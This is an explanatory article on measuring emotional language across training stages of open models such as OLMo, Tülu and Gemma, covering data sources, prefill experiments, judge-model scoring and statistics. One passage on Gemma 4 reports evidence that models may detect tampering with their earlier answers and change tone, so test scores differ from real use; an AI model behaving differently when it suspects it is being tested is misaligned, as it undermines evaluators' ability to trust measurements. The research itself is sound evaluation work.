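# How Emotional Language Changes Across Supervised Fine-Tuning, Preference Tuning and Safety Training

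## Training stages and the checkpoints that are public

A chatbot starts as a *base model*, a large language model that developers have trained only to predict the next word of existing text, most of it from the web. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it usually follows the first lines of a furious complaint with more fury and the first lines of a love letter with more affection. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which is all the further training that makes it answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. The assistant's emotional language is usually different from the base model's. It tends to be even-tempered and polite, offers sympathy in rather standard phrases, and often says it has no feelings if a user asks about them.

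Post-training runs in stages, so comparing the base model with the finished assistant doesn't show which stage changed the tone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model uses six emotional words per thousand and the assistant uses two. One stage may have removed all four, or an early stage may have cut the rate to one and a later stage raised it to two. A developer who wanted a warmer assistant would make different changes in each case.

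To tell the two histories apart, researchers need *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model's weights, from the end of every stage. The *stage effect* is the difference in a measurement between two adjacent checkpoints. Many companies release only the finished assistant, or only the base model and the assistant. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also releases the intermediate models, along with the training data and code. Its two model families are OLMo, which it trains from scratch, and Tülu, which it builds on other developers' base models.

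### What happens at each stage

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) normally comes first. Developers assemble prompts with example answers, called demonstrations, and train the model to reproduce the answers. If the demonstrations open with a line of sympathy whenever someone is upset, the model learns to do the same. SFT gives the model answers to copy but has no direct way of marking an answer as bad.

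*Preference tuning* trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model to score answers. The model can learn any regular difference between the chosen and rejected answers, intended or not. Length is the usual example, and how often an answer apologises could be another.

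In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct one. Training then reinforces the answers that pass. An answer's tone does not affect whether it passes a maths check of this kind.

*Safety training* means training on data meant to make the model refuse or handle harmful requests. A developer can run it as its own stage, but Ai2 mixes the safety examples into the SFT and preference data, which makes their effect hard to measure separately.

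### Three kinds of emotional language

*Affective expression* is emotional language in a model's output, whether or not any feeling lies behind it. It covers several kinds of language that can change independently. Suppose a user writes that her dog of fourteen years died this morning and asks whether the assistant is sad. The assistant could express *first-person affect*, which is emotional language about itself ("Yes, reading that made me sad"). It could offer *user-directed empathy*, which acknowledges, validates or comforts the user's feelings ("I'm so sorry. Fourteen years is a long time to share a home"). It could also give a *denial of feelings* ("As an AI, I don't have feelings").

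An assistant can deny having feelings and then comfort the user at length in the same answer. So a drop in how often it expresses its own feelings does not show that it has become colder towards people. Grammar alone can't distinguish expressing feelings from comforting someone, because "I'm so sorry" has a first-person subject and an emotional adjective but is used to comfort someone else.

The sorting is even harder with base models. The furious complaint is full of first-person emotion, but the "I" is an imaginary customer, and a base model has no settled assistant character to attribute the words to. A researcher who counted those words as first-person affect and saw them disappear after SFT would overestimate how much SFT changed the way the model describes itself.

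### What Ai2 has released

Three technical reports document the models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) covers models that received nearly the same post-training but started from base models Ai2 trained itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family split into Think models, which write out a long reasoning trace before answering, and Instruct models, which answer straight away. The table gives sizes in billions (B) of parameters, a model's adjustable numbers.

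| Release | Sizes | SFT prompts | Preference data | RL prompts | Other public models and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, on Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 939,344 | 271,409 pairs (8B); 334,302 (70B); a separate mix for 405B | 29,946: maths and checkable instructions | An 8B reward model |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 939,104 (7B, 13B); 866,138 (1B, 32B) | About 366,700 prompts (7B); 377,700 (13B) | The same three task sets as Tülu 3 | Thousands of intermediate checkpoints; separately named RL steps at 13B |
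| OLMo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | 2,268,468 (7B); 2,253,916 (32B) | 200,000 prompts | 104,869: maths, code, instructions, general chat | All intermediate base checkpoints; two points on the 32B RL run |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | 2,152,112 | 259,922 prompts | 171,950: the same four domains | Shares its base models with Think |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | None | None | 13,300 for maths, plus samples from the Think set | Separate models for maths, code, instructions, general chat and a mix |

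Public checkpoints from within a stage are plentiful for base training but much scarcer for post-training. Ai2's promise to release "all" intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 3 appears in its description of base training. Two useful post-training checkpoints come from the reinforcement learning run for Ai2's 32B Think model. Ai2 stopped the run after 750 steps and released the result as OLMo 3, then continued it to 2,300 steps and released that as OLMo 3.1. The data and starting point are the same, so any difference in tone between the two models comes from the additional training.

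The other case is OLMo 2 13B. After one round of RLVR on mixed tasks, Walsh and colleagues found that its maths scores were lower than those of an earlier development model, so they ran a second round on grade-school word problems alone and a third on competition problems alone. Neither of those last two rounds rewards any particular way of talking to people, so a shift in emotional language during them would have to be a side effect.

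For RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference tuning. One variant was trained on general chat. RL-Zero is about as close as these releases come to reward optimization without demonstrations.

### Whose tone the demonstrations carry

Most of the answers that these models learn to imitate came from other language models, which is probably the most important fact about their tone. Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. They took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real people's chatbot logs and their biggest source of everyday conversation. Real users wrote those prompts in whatever mood they were in, but GPT-4 wrote the answers that the model learns to imitate.

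Human-written chat answers do exist in the Tülu 3 mix. Expert workers wrote the 9,500 examples of a dataset called No Robots, and volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, of which Ai2 used 7,132. Together they come to under 2% of the prompts. Maths accounts for about 36%, and a worked solution in algebra offers little occasion for emotional language of any kind. (Ai2 also generated many of the maths and coding prompts from some 250,000 "personas", such as a machine learning researcher. These vary the problems and do not give the answers a personality.)

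The OLMo 3 Instruct and Think models were trained on answers from different models. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues used 302,406 WildChat prompts and replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the Think models, they used 83,054 WildChat prompts at the 7B size and took the answers to chat and safety prompts from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If the Think and Instruct models comfort users differently after SFT, researchers should first check whether DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 differ in the same way.

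Some of the filtering bears on denials of feelings in particular. While preparing the SFT data for OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues noticed that synthetic prompts mentioning a date cutoff tended to go with unwanted answers that began "As an AI language model...", though they give no count. They filtered those prompts out of the mix for the 1B and 32B models, but the 7B and 13B models had already used the unfiltered version. Comparing the two groups of models doesn't isolate the effect of those prompts, because the newer mix also drops maths examples on which repeated answers disagreed, and the models differ in size.

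Ai2 also removed Tülu 3 examples that contained certain keywords, including "OpenAI", and answers with information about models or their developers, presumably to stop the model from claiming to be ChatGPT. This filter would also remove answers such as "As a language model developed by OpenAI, I do not have emotions", so it may have reduced the number of denials of emotion in the data. However, the safety data include CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. One of its categories is "humanizing" requests, a label that suggests questions that treat the model as a person. If the SFT data explicitly demonstrate denying feelings anywhere, they most likely do so here.

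### Who picked the preferred answers

The preference pairs changed more between releases than any other part of the recipe. For each Tülu 3 prompt, Ai2 drew four models at random from a pool and had each one answer. GPT-4o was the *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's output, and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 averaged each answer's four ratings, used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. In 19,444 of the pairs, one of the answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. For OLMo 2, Ai2 used a pool of 20 models, all with permissive licences, and kept the same judge and four criteria.

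Warmth is not one of the headings. A comforting answer therefore scores higher only if GPT-4o counts comfort as part of being helpful, and first-person affect such as "reading that made me sad" might score lower if GPT-4o rates it as dishonest coming from a machine. Both are guesses about the judge. Lambert and colleagues tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts and found that the resulting models performed almost identically, with average benchmark scores from 56.6 to 57.3. But those benchmarks cover things like maths, knowledge and coding, so the judges could still differ in how they rate sympathy.

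OLMo 3 Think uses no judge at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model in the same family. In this approach, which they call delta learning, the model learns from the gap in quality between the two answers, so neither needs to be excellent. Nobody compared the two for tone. If the large Qwen model is more restrained or more effusive than the small one, DPO pushes OLMo in that direction on every prompt where the difference appears.

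The Instruct models use the same large-against-small pairs, with reasoning switched off, plus pairs that a GPT model judged. For the judged pairs, Ai2 included weak models among the candidates and used the worst answer as the rejected one, because earlier attempts with uniformly good candidates had failed to improve on the OLMo 2 data. The data also includes 10,000 prompts for multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last reply.

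Ai2 also limited length differences in its preference data, which could affect empathy. Chosen answers are usually longer than rejected ones, and a model tuned on such pairs becomes wordy. To get short, direct answers, Ai2 kept only the chat and multi-turn pairs whose two answers differed by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Such answers leave out things like a paragraph of sympathy before the advice. Whether the Instruct models lost this sympathy would need to be tested, but the length limit could explain a drop in user-directed empathy after DPO, so one would want to compare answers of similar length before drawing any other conclusion.

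For the Think pairs, Ai2 filtered the chosen answers for mentions of other models' identities but did not filter the rejected ones. Statements such as "I am Qwen" can therefore remain only in the rejected answers, which DPO trains the model to make less likely. If denials of feelings tend to occur in the same sentences, DPO may make those less likely too.

"The effect of DPO" therefore means different things across the table. It is the effect of GPT-4o's ratings in OLMo 2, and of preferring a large Qwen model's responses to a small one's in OLMo 3 Think.

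### What reinforcement learning rewards

In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, this stage fits the name RLVR. The tasks are grade-school word problems, competition maths and instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one earns nothing. Training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Since training doesn't reward any emotional tone and the penalty discourages drift, a large change in affective expression at this stage would be surprising.

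In OLMo 3, by contrast, about a fifth of the RL prompts for Think and 29% of those for Instruct are general chat, which has no program to check the answers. A judge model, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning switched off, instead scores each answer's quality from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Tone can therefore affect the reward through the judge's scores. Ettinger and colleagues still call the stage RLVR in places, but describe the rewards as a mixture of verifiable ones and judge scores. Ai2 also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so there is less to limit how far the model changes.

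The WildChat chat prompts include a lot of role-play. In an intermediate version of the data with 57,819 samples, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, so Ai2 capped each character at ten appearances. Role-play is one of the few settings where users explicitly ask for strong feeling in the first person, so the cap leaves fewer cases in which the judge could reward it.

### Where the safety data enter

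The same three safety collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, appear in the SFT data for all of these models. The latter two contain direct and adversarial requests, some harmful and some that only look harmful. Together, the three collections make up about 12% of the SFT prompts in Tülu 3, 4% in OLMo 3 Think and 5% in OLMo 3 Instruct. They also make up about 6% of the preference data for Think and 10% for Instruct. OLMo 2 follows the Tülu 3 recipe. The RL datasets have no safety category, although the chat prompts that Ai2 sampled from the Tülu 3 SFT data may include a few safety prompts.

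No release has a checkpoint from just before or just after safety training, so the measured effect of the SFT stage always includes the effect of the safety demonstrations, and the same is true of DPO. A cooler tone after SFT could come from a hundred thousand refusals or from several hundred thousand maths solutions, and comparing the checkpoints before and after SFT cannot show which.

A clean comparison requires a model trained without the safety examples. Lambert and colleagues trained an 8B SFT model this way to see how the safety data affected benchmark scores. They published the scores, but the model is not in their list of released checkpoints.

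### Branches, averages and hand-picked models

Ettinger and colleagues began SFT for the OLMo 3 Instruct models from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model, because this "warm start" raised the average benchmark score of a trial 7B model from 44.5 to 47.8. The Instruct model has been through two rounds of SFT, first on DeepSeek R1's chat answers and then on GPT-4.1's. To isolate the second round, a researcher would need to subtract the Think SFT checkpoint, because subtracting the base model gives the combined effect of both rounds. The Think line continues from the same SFT checkpoint to its own DPO and RL models, and RL-Zero branches directly from the base model.

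Ai2's "base models" have also already been trained on some assistant-style text. This text appears in midtraining, a shorter phase on selected material that follows pretraining. In OLMo 2, a collection of instructions with answers makes up between 11% and 17% of the midtraining mix. For OLMo 3, the researchers added instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. The models may therefore have shifted somewhat towards an assistant's register before the first official post-training checkpoint, in which case the measured effect of SFT would be too small. The intermediate checkpoints from base training can be used to check this.

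Several published checkpoints combine the weights of models from separate training runs. The OLMo 2 7B base model is the average of three midtraining runs, and the 13B and 32B base models are each the average of four. The OLMo 3 Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted merge of two models trained with different learning rates. This kind of averaging improves benchmark scores, but its effect on tone is unknown.

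Ai2 trains each stage several times and keeps one result. At 70B, three SFT runs of Tülu 3 that differed only in the random seed had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6, and Ai2 released the best one. For OLMo 3, the researchers also used what they call "vibe tests", in which they asked each candidate a set of questions and read the answers. The reinforcement learning for Instruct started from two DPO candidates, one with the best scores and one with slightly lower scores that did better on the vibe tests. Vibe tests pick up how an assistant comes across, so part of what looks like an effect of the training objective may reflect the taste of the people who chose the checkpoint. An estimate of how much tone varies from seed to seed would help, but it can't be made from the released models alone.

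Soon after the first release of OLMo 2, Ai2 discovered that the Instruct models split text into tokens differently from the base models. It retrained the Instruct models and relabelled the old ones "preview". Anyone measuring the effect of a training stage therefore needs two checkpoints from the same series, either preview or retrained.

### Running the stages again

Because the data and code are public, researchers outside Ai2 can make the missing checkpoints themselves. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology reran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with 0.135% of the tokens replaced by their own documents. They kept Ai2's official run as the comparison and put both models through the whole post-training recipe of SFT, DPO, a round of RLVR on maths and instructions, and another on maths alone, with identical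 data, order and seeds. They also worked out that the 1B Instruct model Ai2 released comes from step 2,000 of that last round, not its end.

The researchers studied whether one can detect that a model has trained on a given document, not emotional language, but one result is suggestive. Training on a document once made the model assign it a slightly higher probability, and 89% of that average effect remained after post-training when the researchers scored the raw text without any chat formatting. Post-training evidently left most of this trace of midtraining in place. If the same holds for the emotional range that a base model picks up from human text, then an assistant's tone is flat because its tendencies have changed, and it could still write with that range. This is a big assumption, since the likelihood of a document and the tone of a reply are very different measurements.

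The same method can be applied directly to tone, though. To find out how the safety data affect an assistant's tone, a group could rerun SFT without them and compare the result with a normal run from the same seed. This would be fairly cheap for smaller models. Lambert and colleagues trained their final 8B SFT model in six hours on 32 GPUs, which would cost less than $400 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume in their cost estimate.

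## Measuring emotional language the same way at every checkpoint

The effect of a training stage is the difference between measurements taken before and after it, so both checkpoints need the same test. This is fairly easy for two models that have been through SFT, since both will answer a question. The base model often won't, yet any claim about how post-training changed an assistant's tone needs the base model as its baseline.

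### When the base model doesn't answer

A chat prompt contains special markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's turn, and models mostly learn what these mean in post-training. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen base model produced only gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts. In *ContractBench* (2026), ten base models all scored 0% on the 33 tasks because every task required the model to call a software tool in a format that base models lack. A model that never makes a valid call has no chance to show the skill being measured, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the skill comes from post-training, although the paper treats them as clean evidence that it does.

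An emotion score doesn't measure how a base model responds to the user if the model fails to answer, and this error can be hard to notice. If the model produces gibberish, it can score low on negative emotion because the text contains no frustrated sentences. If it instead continues the prompt as a forum thread, it may score high because it has written an angry post by an imaginary stranger.

The usual way to get answers from a base model is to show it a few worked examples, because it tends to continue the pattern. For instance, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the base models three questions with answers before the real question, but gave the assistants only the real question, in their normal chat format. With this method, the two kinds of model receive different prompts.

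*The Grounding Gap* (2026) shows how much the prompt format can affect such comparisons. Its experiments had models list properties of abstract concepts and counted how many concerned internal states. With the original prompt, more than half of the base models' outputs could not be parsed. With three examples in the prompt, 23.9% of the properties from a Gemma base model concerned internal states. The figure for the assistant version was 22.7% in its chat format with one example, which suggests that post-training changed almost nothing, but 17.1% in the base model's three-example format. Using the same format for both models increased the apparent effect of post-training from about one percentage point to about seven.

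The choice of examples can also create the difference being measured. When two of the three examples emphasised one category of property, the base models shifted towards that category by 6 to 8 percentage points and the assistants by 3 to 4. Prompting a base model with three tearful examples would probably make it appear very emotional.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, instead tested every checkpoint in a format that the base model can handle. The aim was to find out whether a model becomes more likely to repeat a game move after the transcript records that the move failed. Gumaan gave all five public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B the same transcripts, which had lines for a referee and a player and stopped where the player had to move. Gumaan measured the probability that each checkpoint gave to one particular move, so there was no free text to score. As a check, Gumaan repeated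 the test on the four post-trained checkpoints in their own chat format, and the largest change came at the same stage as in the shared format.

The same design would work for tone. A researcher could measure the probability each checkpoint assigns to "I'm so sorry" after the same opening. But this only tests wording the researcher thought of, and a model can express sympathy in many other ways.

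### The prefill method

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) made the most direct comparison of emotional language in base models and assistants. They did so after finding that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, writes text that reads like distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Across 4,000 answers, 35% of Gemma's reached what they call high frustration. The figure was below 1% for every model they tried outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

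They wanted to know whether this came from pretraining or post-training, but the rejection test was a poor way to find out. Apart from the problem of chat format, the test lets each model write its own conversation history, which strongly affects its later answers. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a placeholder, about 14% of its answers to impossible puzzles were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when it could see its earlier answers. A slight difference between two checkpoints on the first turn may therefore lead to very different conversations by the fifth.

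So they used a *prefill*, an opening that the experimenter supplies and the model must continue:

1. They took 20 highly frustrated answers from the Gemma assistant, ten to impossible number puzzles and ten to text questions.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the point in each conversation where the assistant first used emotional language.
3. They cut each puzzle answer in two places: 20 tokens into the turn, while it was still neutral, and at the first emotional expression. They cut the text answers only at the emotional expression, because early cuts there led to very little emotion.
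4. Claude paraphrased the cut-off turn, so that the other models would not be continuing Gemma's style. "Incredibly frustrated with myself" became "extremely annoyed with myself".
5. The base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 3 32B (3.1 for the assistant) each continued every opening 50 times. A judge model scored the new text without the opening.

That makes 30 openings and 1,500 continuations per model. The early cut tests whether a model introduces distress by itself, and the later cut tests whether it continues distress that is already there.

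For scoring, Claude Sonnet 4 finds the single most negative quotation in a text and rates it from 0 to 10.

| Score | Level of negative emotion | Example in the judge's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1–2 | Slight | "i am confused" |
| 3–4 | Moderate | "this is crazy, i give up" |
| 5–6 | Strong | "i am going insane" |
| 7–8 | Very strong | "this is ridiculous, get me out of here" |
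| 9–10 | Extreme | "i am going insane", four times in a row |

High frustration means a score of 5 or more. Trying a puzzle again and again doesn't count unless the model also uses openly frustrated, angry or distressed language. As a check on the judge, GPT-5-mini rescored 260 answers from the rejection tests with the same instructions. The two judges' scores had a correlation of r = 0.792 and were within one point of each other for 78% of the answers.

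### What the continuations showed

The three base models were broadly similar. On the number puzzles, none had a mean score above 1.5. On the text questions, the means ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and high-frustration continuations made up 14% of OLMo's output, 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's.

The assistants differed much more. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, the Gemma assistant produced high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model, while the Qwen and OLMo assistants produced none. On text questions, OLMo's base model was the most likely of the three to produce upset responses, but its assistant's responses are among the calmest from the models that Soligo and colleagues tested.

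The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. The 14% for base OLMo comes from 500 continuations of ten openings. Two openings that each led to an outburst in 35 of their 50 continuations would produce the same 14%, even if the other eight never did. All the openings come from conversations in which the Gemma assistant had already expressed frustration, and only the final turn was paraphrased, so the earlier turns kept Gemma's wording. Both choices could raise the Gemma assistant's score, but they don't easily explain why the Qwen and OLMo assistants score lower than their own base models on the same openings.

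Cutting the text at the first emotional word also suits a base model rather well, because the model continues emotional text as it would any other. Following "I'm extremely annoyed with myself" with more of the same doesn't show a particular temperament. The neutral openings are better evidence of what a model does unprompted, but they cover only the number puzzles.

Soligo and colleagues list the lack of training details and checkpoints as a limitation. They could compare Gemma before and after post-training but could not tell which part of post-training amplified its distress, and they suggest studying what in OLMo's training suppresses distress. The same suggestion appears in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Gemma Needs Help*. Such a study is quite practical for OLMo, since someone could run the same 30 openings on its public checkpoints after each round of SFT, after DPO and after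 reinforcement learning.

### Gemma 4 and the limits of a prefill

*Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (Dhoot and Shah, 2026) repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4, the next generation of Google's model. Its frustration scores still rose with each turn and were slightly higher than other models', but far below Gemma 3's. Dhoot and Shah then rewrote the model's first six turns to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3's scores stayed at the same level afterwards, while Gemma 4's dropped sharply as soon as it wrote its own replies. On maths puzzles, Gemma 4's scores stayed above their usual level but below 5.

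Dhoot and Shah don't know why, and the comparison can't show it, because Gemma 4 is a new model whose pretraining may have changed along with its post-training. Their result does expose a weakness in using prefills to compare checkpoints. They mention some evidence that models can detect tampering with their earlier answers. A base model will continue almost any opening, but a late checkpoint may detect that it didn't write the prefill and switch to a different tone. Its low score would then partly measure its resistance to prefills, and a user who never supplies one might see a different tone. Testing the post-trained checkpoints again without a prefill would help separate this resistance from their usual tone.

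Gemma 4 also writes out its reasoning before it replies. As the rejections went on, its replies became more frustrated while its reasoning stayed analytical. The error bars for this comparison are wide, but anyone who measures the OLMo 3 Think models should score the reasoning and the reply separately.

### Word lists, judge models and people

Scoring emotional language with a word list takes the least computation and treats every checkpoint the same way, but the scores can be misleading. For each model, Soligo and colleagues looked for the words most over-represented in the number-puzzle answers that scored highest for frustration. For Gemma these included "struggling", "frustrated" and "breath". For OLMo they were "frac", "denominator", "numerator" and other arithmetic terms, because even its highest-scoring answers were almost entirely technical. A list built from Gemma's answers would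 be useful for Gemma but might miss the ways another model expresses distress. It would also miss capital letters and the 32 crying emojis at the end of one Gemma answer.

Judge models read the whole text, but they still make some of the mistakes a word list would make. OLMo's highest score on everyday requests was a 5, for a garbled passage about fonts that contained the phrase "unbearable text mode". GPT-5.2 also got a 5, apparently because it wrote that a cylinder's radius would have to "expand violently". A few such errors hardly affect a rate of 35%, but they could account for most of a rate below 1%, so a person should read every high-scoring answer from checkpoints with low rates.

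The frustration scale is also narrow. It covers only negative emotion, so delight and affection score 0. It leaves out empathy towards the user as well, so a fall from 14% to zero doesn't show whether warmth towards the user changed. The instructions are to find where "the model" expresses emotion, but they include no rule for text in which the "I" is an invented customer.

People often disagree about emotion, even though they are the obvious standard for checking a judge. In the data used in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), three to five people labelled each comment with 27 emotions plus neutral, and they all chose the same label for only 13.6% of the comments. Agreement was much higher in *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), where three people were unanimous on 62.6% of the passages, probably partly because that task used nine categories. The majority vote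 of three language models matched the human majority 58.1% of the time.

Agreement between two judge models is limited evidence that their scores are accurate. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that language models generally agree with one another about emotions more than human annotators do. The correlation of 0.792 between Claude's and GPT-5-mini's scores could therefore come partly from habits the models share. It would also be just as high if one judge scored every answer a point higher than the other, because correlation doesn't measure constant differences.

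Judge models seem to be even less reliable at rating empathy. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared model and human ratings of therapy dialogue. Agreement was 0.749 for interpretation and 0.601 for emotional reactions, which sound closest to the comfort that an assistant offers. The human raters also had trouble with emotional reactions. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) had people and judge models imagine an answer without its supportive sentences, then rate how far reassurance had crowded out the help that the user asked for. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, outside raters scored 0.82 with the two researchers and 0.49 with the judge models. Ariel and Laban recommend using judge models for screening and people for the headline comparisons.

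If a judge is wrong by the same amount at every checkpoint, its errors cancel when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's. Errors that depend on something a training stage changes, such as format or length, can distort the comparison. A sensible check is to have people score perhaps a hundred answers from each checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and see whether the gap between their scores and the judge's stays constant.

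The choice of control also matters. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared the Gemma 3 27B assistant's responses in conversations full of rejection with its responses in control conversations that had the same task and number of turns but no provocation. With rejection, the mean frustration score was 5.83 for puzzles and 4.58 for everyday requests. In the control conversations, it was 3.08 for puzzles and 0.33 for requests, so rejection added 2.75 points for puzzles and 4.25 for requests. Doing the same subtraction at each checkpoint would separate a general change in tone from a change in how the model reacts to being told it is wrong.

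A model's self-reports can't replace these measurements. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma a standard questionnaire about negative mood. Its self-reported mood was worst with a partner who kept changing the demands, but the judge found the most frustration on ordinary requests. Readings from the model's internal activations did not all peak in the same place either. The judge's results closely matched a second model's blind review, but the researchers had not yet compared them with people's judgments.

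### Longer answers have more room for emotion

The frustration scale scores the worst moment in an answer, so longer answers tend to score higher. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being an outburst, a ten-sentence answer has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a forty-sentence answer has about a 33% chance. A training stage that made answers four times as long would therefore roughly triple the share containing an outburst, even if each sentence were no more likely to be one. Counting emotional words per thousand words has the opposite problem, because neutral text lowers the rate. The same line of sympathy produces a lower rate when it comes before a long worked solution than before a short one.

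Training does change length by about this much. When Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on calm answers, its average reply to one set of puzzles grew from 447 words to 836 in one version and 1,074 in another. The share of ordinary words, as opposed to numbers and symbols, rose from 49% to 59% and 69%, respectively. The researchers suspect that the extra prose gave the models more opportunities to express emotion.

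Length can also affect how the judge rates a text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and some other judges preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Those were judgements of quality and may not carry over to emotion ratings, but they are a reason to test the particular judge being used. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a simple test, which is to subtract the human score from the judge's score for each answer and see whether the difference grows with length. In its example, the difference grew by 0.23 points for about every 9.5 extra words, and none of the earlier checks on the judges' consistency had detected it. The data were simulated with this bias built in, so the example can't show how biased real judges are.

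To adjust for length, one could score only the first 200 tokens of every answer or compare answers of similar length. But if DPO shortens answers by removing the paragraph of sympathy, the model becomes less comforting because its answers are shorter, and an adjusted score would hide that change. It seems best to report scores with and without the adjustment.

### Adding up the stages

Once every checkpoint has a score m on the same prompts, the total change is the sum of the stage effects:

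m(final) − m(base) = [m(SFT) − m(base)] + [m(DPO) − m(SFT)] + [m(final) − m(DPO)]

The changes at each training stage add up to the total change whatever the scores are, because the scores at the intermediate checkpoints cancel. Percentage reductions don't add up like this, so each change must be a plain difference in scores. If some stages raise the score and others lower it, one stage may account for more than 100% of the total change.

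Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts the same 200 prompts to four checkpoints and marks each answer as frustrated or not.

| Checkpoint | Frustrated answers | Stage effect (percentage points) | Prompts that stopped being frustrated | Prompts that became frustrated | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 (30%) | | | | |
| SFT | 24 (12%) | −18 | 44 | 8 | below 0.000001 |
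| DPO | 10 (5%) | −7 | 17 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Final | 12 (6%) | +1 | 3 | 5 | 0.73 |

The total change is −24 points, which is −18 − 7 + 1. Because the prompts are paired, the researcher can judge whether a stage effect could be chance with the *McNemar test*, which uses only the prompts whose label changed. If DPO made no difference, each changed prompt would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twenty prompts changed at DPO, 17 of them towards calm. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about three times in a thousand. At the last stage the split is 3 to 5, which a fair coin would often produce.

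Ariel and Laban used this test on OLMo 2 7B checkpoints. For scores from 0 to 10, a paired sign-flip test serves a similar purpose. It takes the score difference for each prompt and calculates how often randomly reversing the signs would give an average at least as large as the real one. Jhaveri and colleagues used it with only twelve scenarios per setting. On ordinary requests, the scores for all twelve moved in the same direction, which gave p = 0.002 after correction for testing four settings.

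Both tests treat the prompts as independent, but fifty continuations of one opening, or twenty puzzles made from one template, are not fifty or twenty separate pieces of evidence. Gumaan accounted for this by resampling whole game positions, each with all its test items, when calculating the margins of error.

A small p-value is good evidence that these two checkpoints differ on prompts like these, but it doesn't show that repeating the training stage would produce the same difference.

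### A stage is more than its algorithm

The change reported as "−7 at DPO" may not be due to direct preference optimization alone, because much else changes at the same stage. In the rerun of OLMo 2 1B by Banaei and colleagues, the starting model and dataset changed at every stage, and the random seed was 1 for SFT, 111 for DPO and 1 again for RLVR.

Gumaan found that most of the tendency to repeat failed moves disappeared at DPO, but notes that one series of checkpoints at one size can't show whether DPO or this particular preference data was responsible. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, once with DPO on the preference pairs and once with ordinary imitation of the chosen answers, and repeat both with several seeds.

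A stage's measured effect depends partly on its place in the sequence, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. In the invented example, SFT leaves frustration in 12% of answers, so DPO can lower it by 12 points at most. If DPO had come first, it could have lowered it by up to 30 points. A small effect late in the sequence is therefore weak evidence that the method itself has little effect.

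Comparing checkpoints also requires checking which model each training stage started from. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measured how the OLMo 3 models make risky choices and found clear differences between the Think and Instruct lines, but no systematic change at DPO or reinforcement learning. It suggests that the lines may diverge at the first SFT stage. But Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so this doesn't compare two separate training routes from the same base model.

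*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which follows social bias through the OLMo 2 models, had a related problem with midtraining. The 7B and 13B base models are averages of several runs, so the study used one run to represent the midtraining phase. SFT started from the averaged model rather than that run's last checkpoint, so a graph drawn through both can show a jump at SFT that comes from the averaging. Checking for duplicate files is also worthwhile. The study found that the main release of OLMo 2 13B Instruct is identical to the checkpoint labelled step 360, so comparing the two would give an effect of exactly zero.

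### Learning to answer can look like something else
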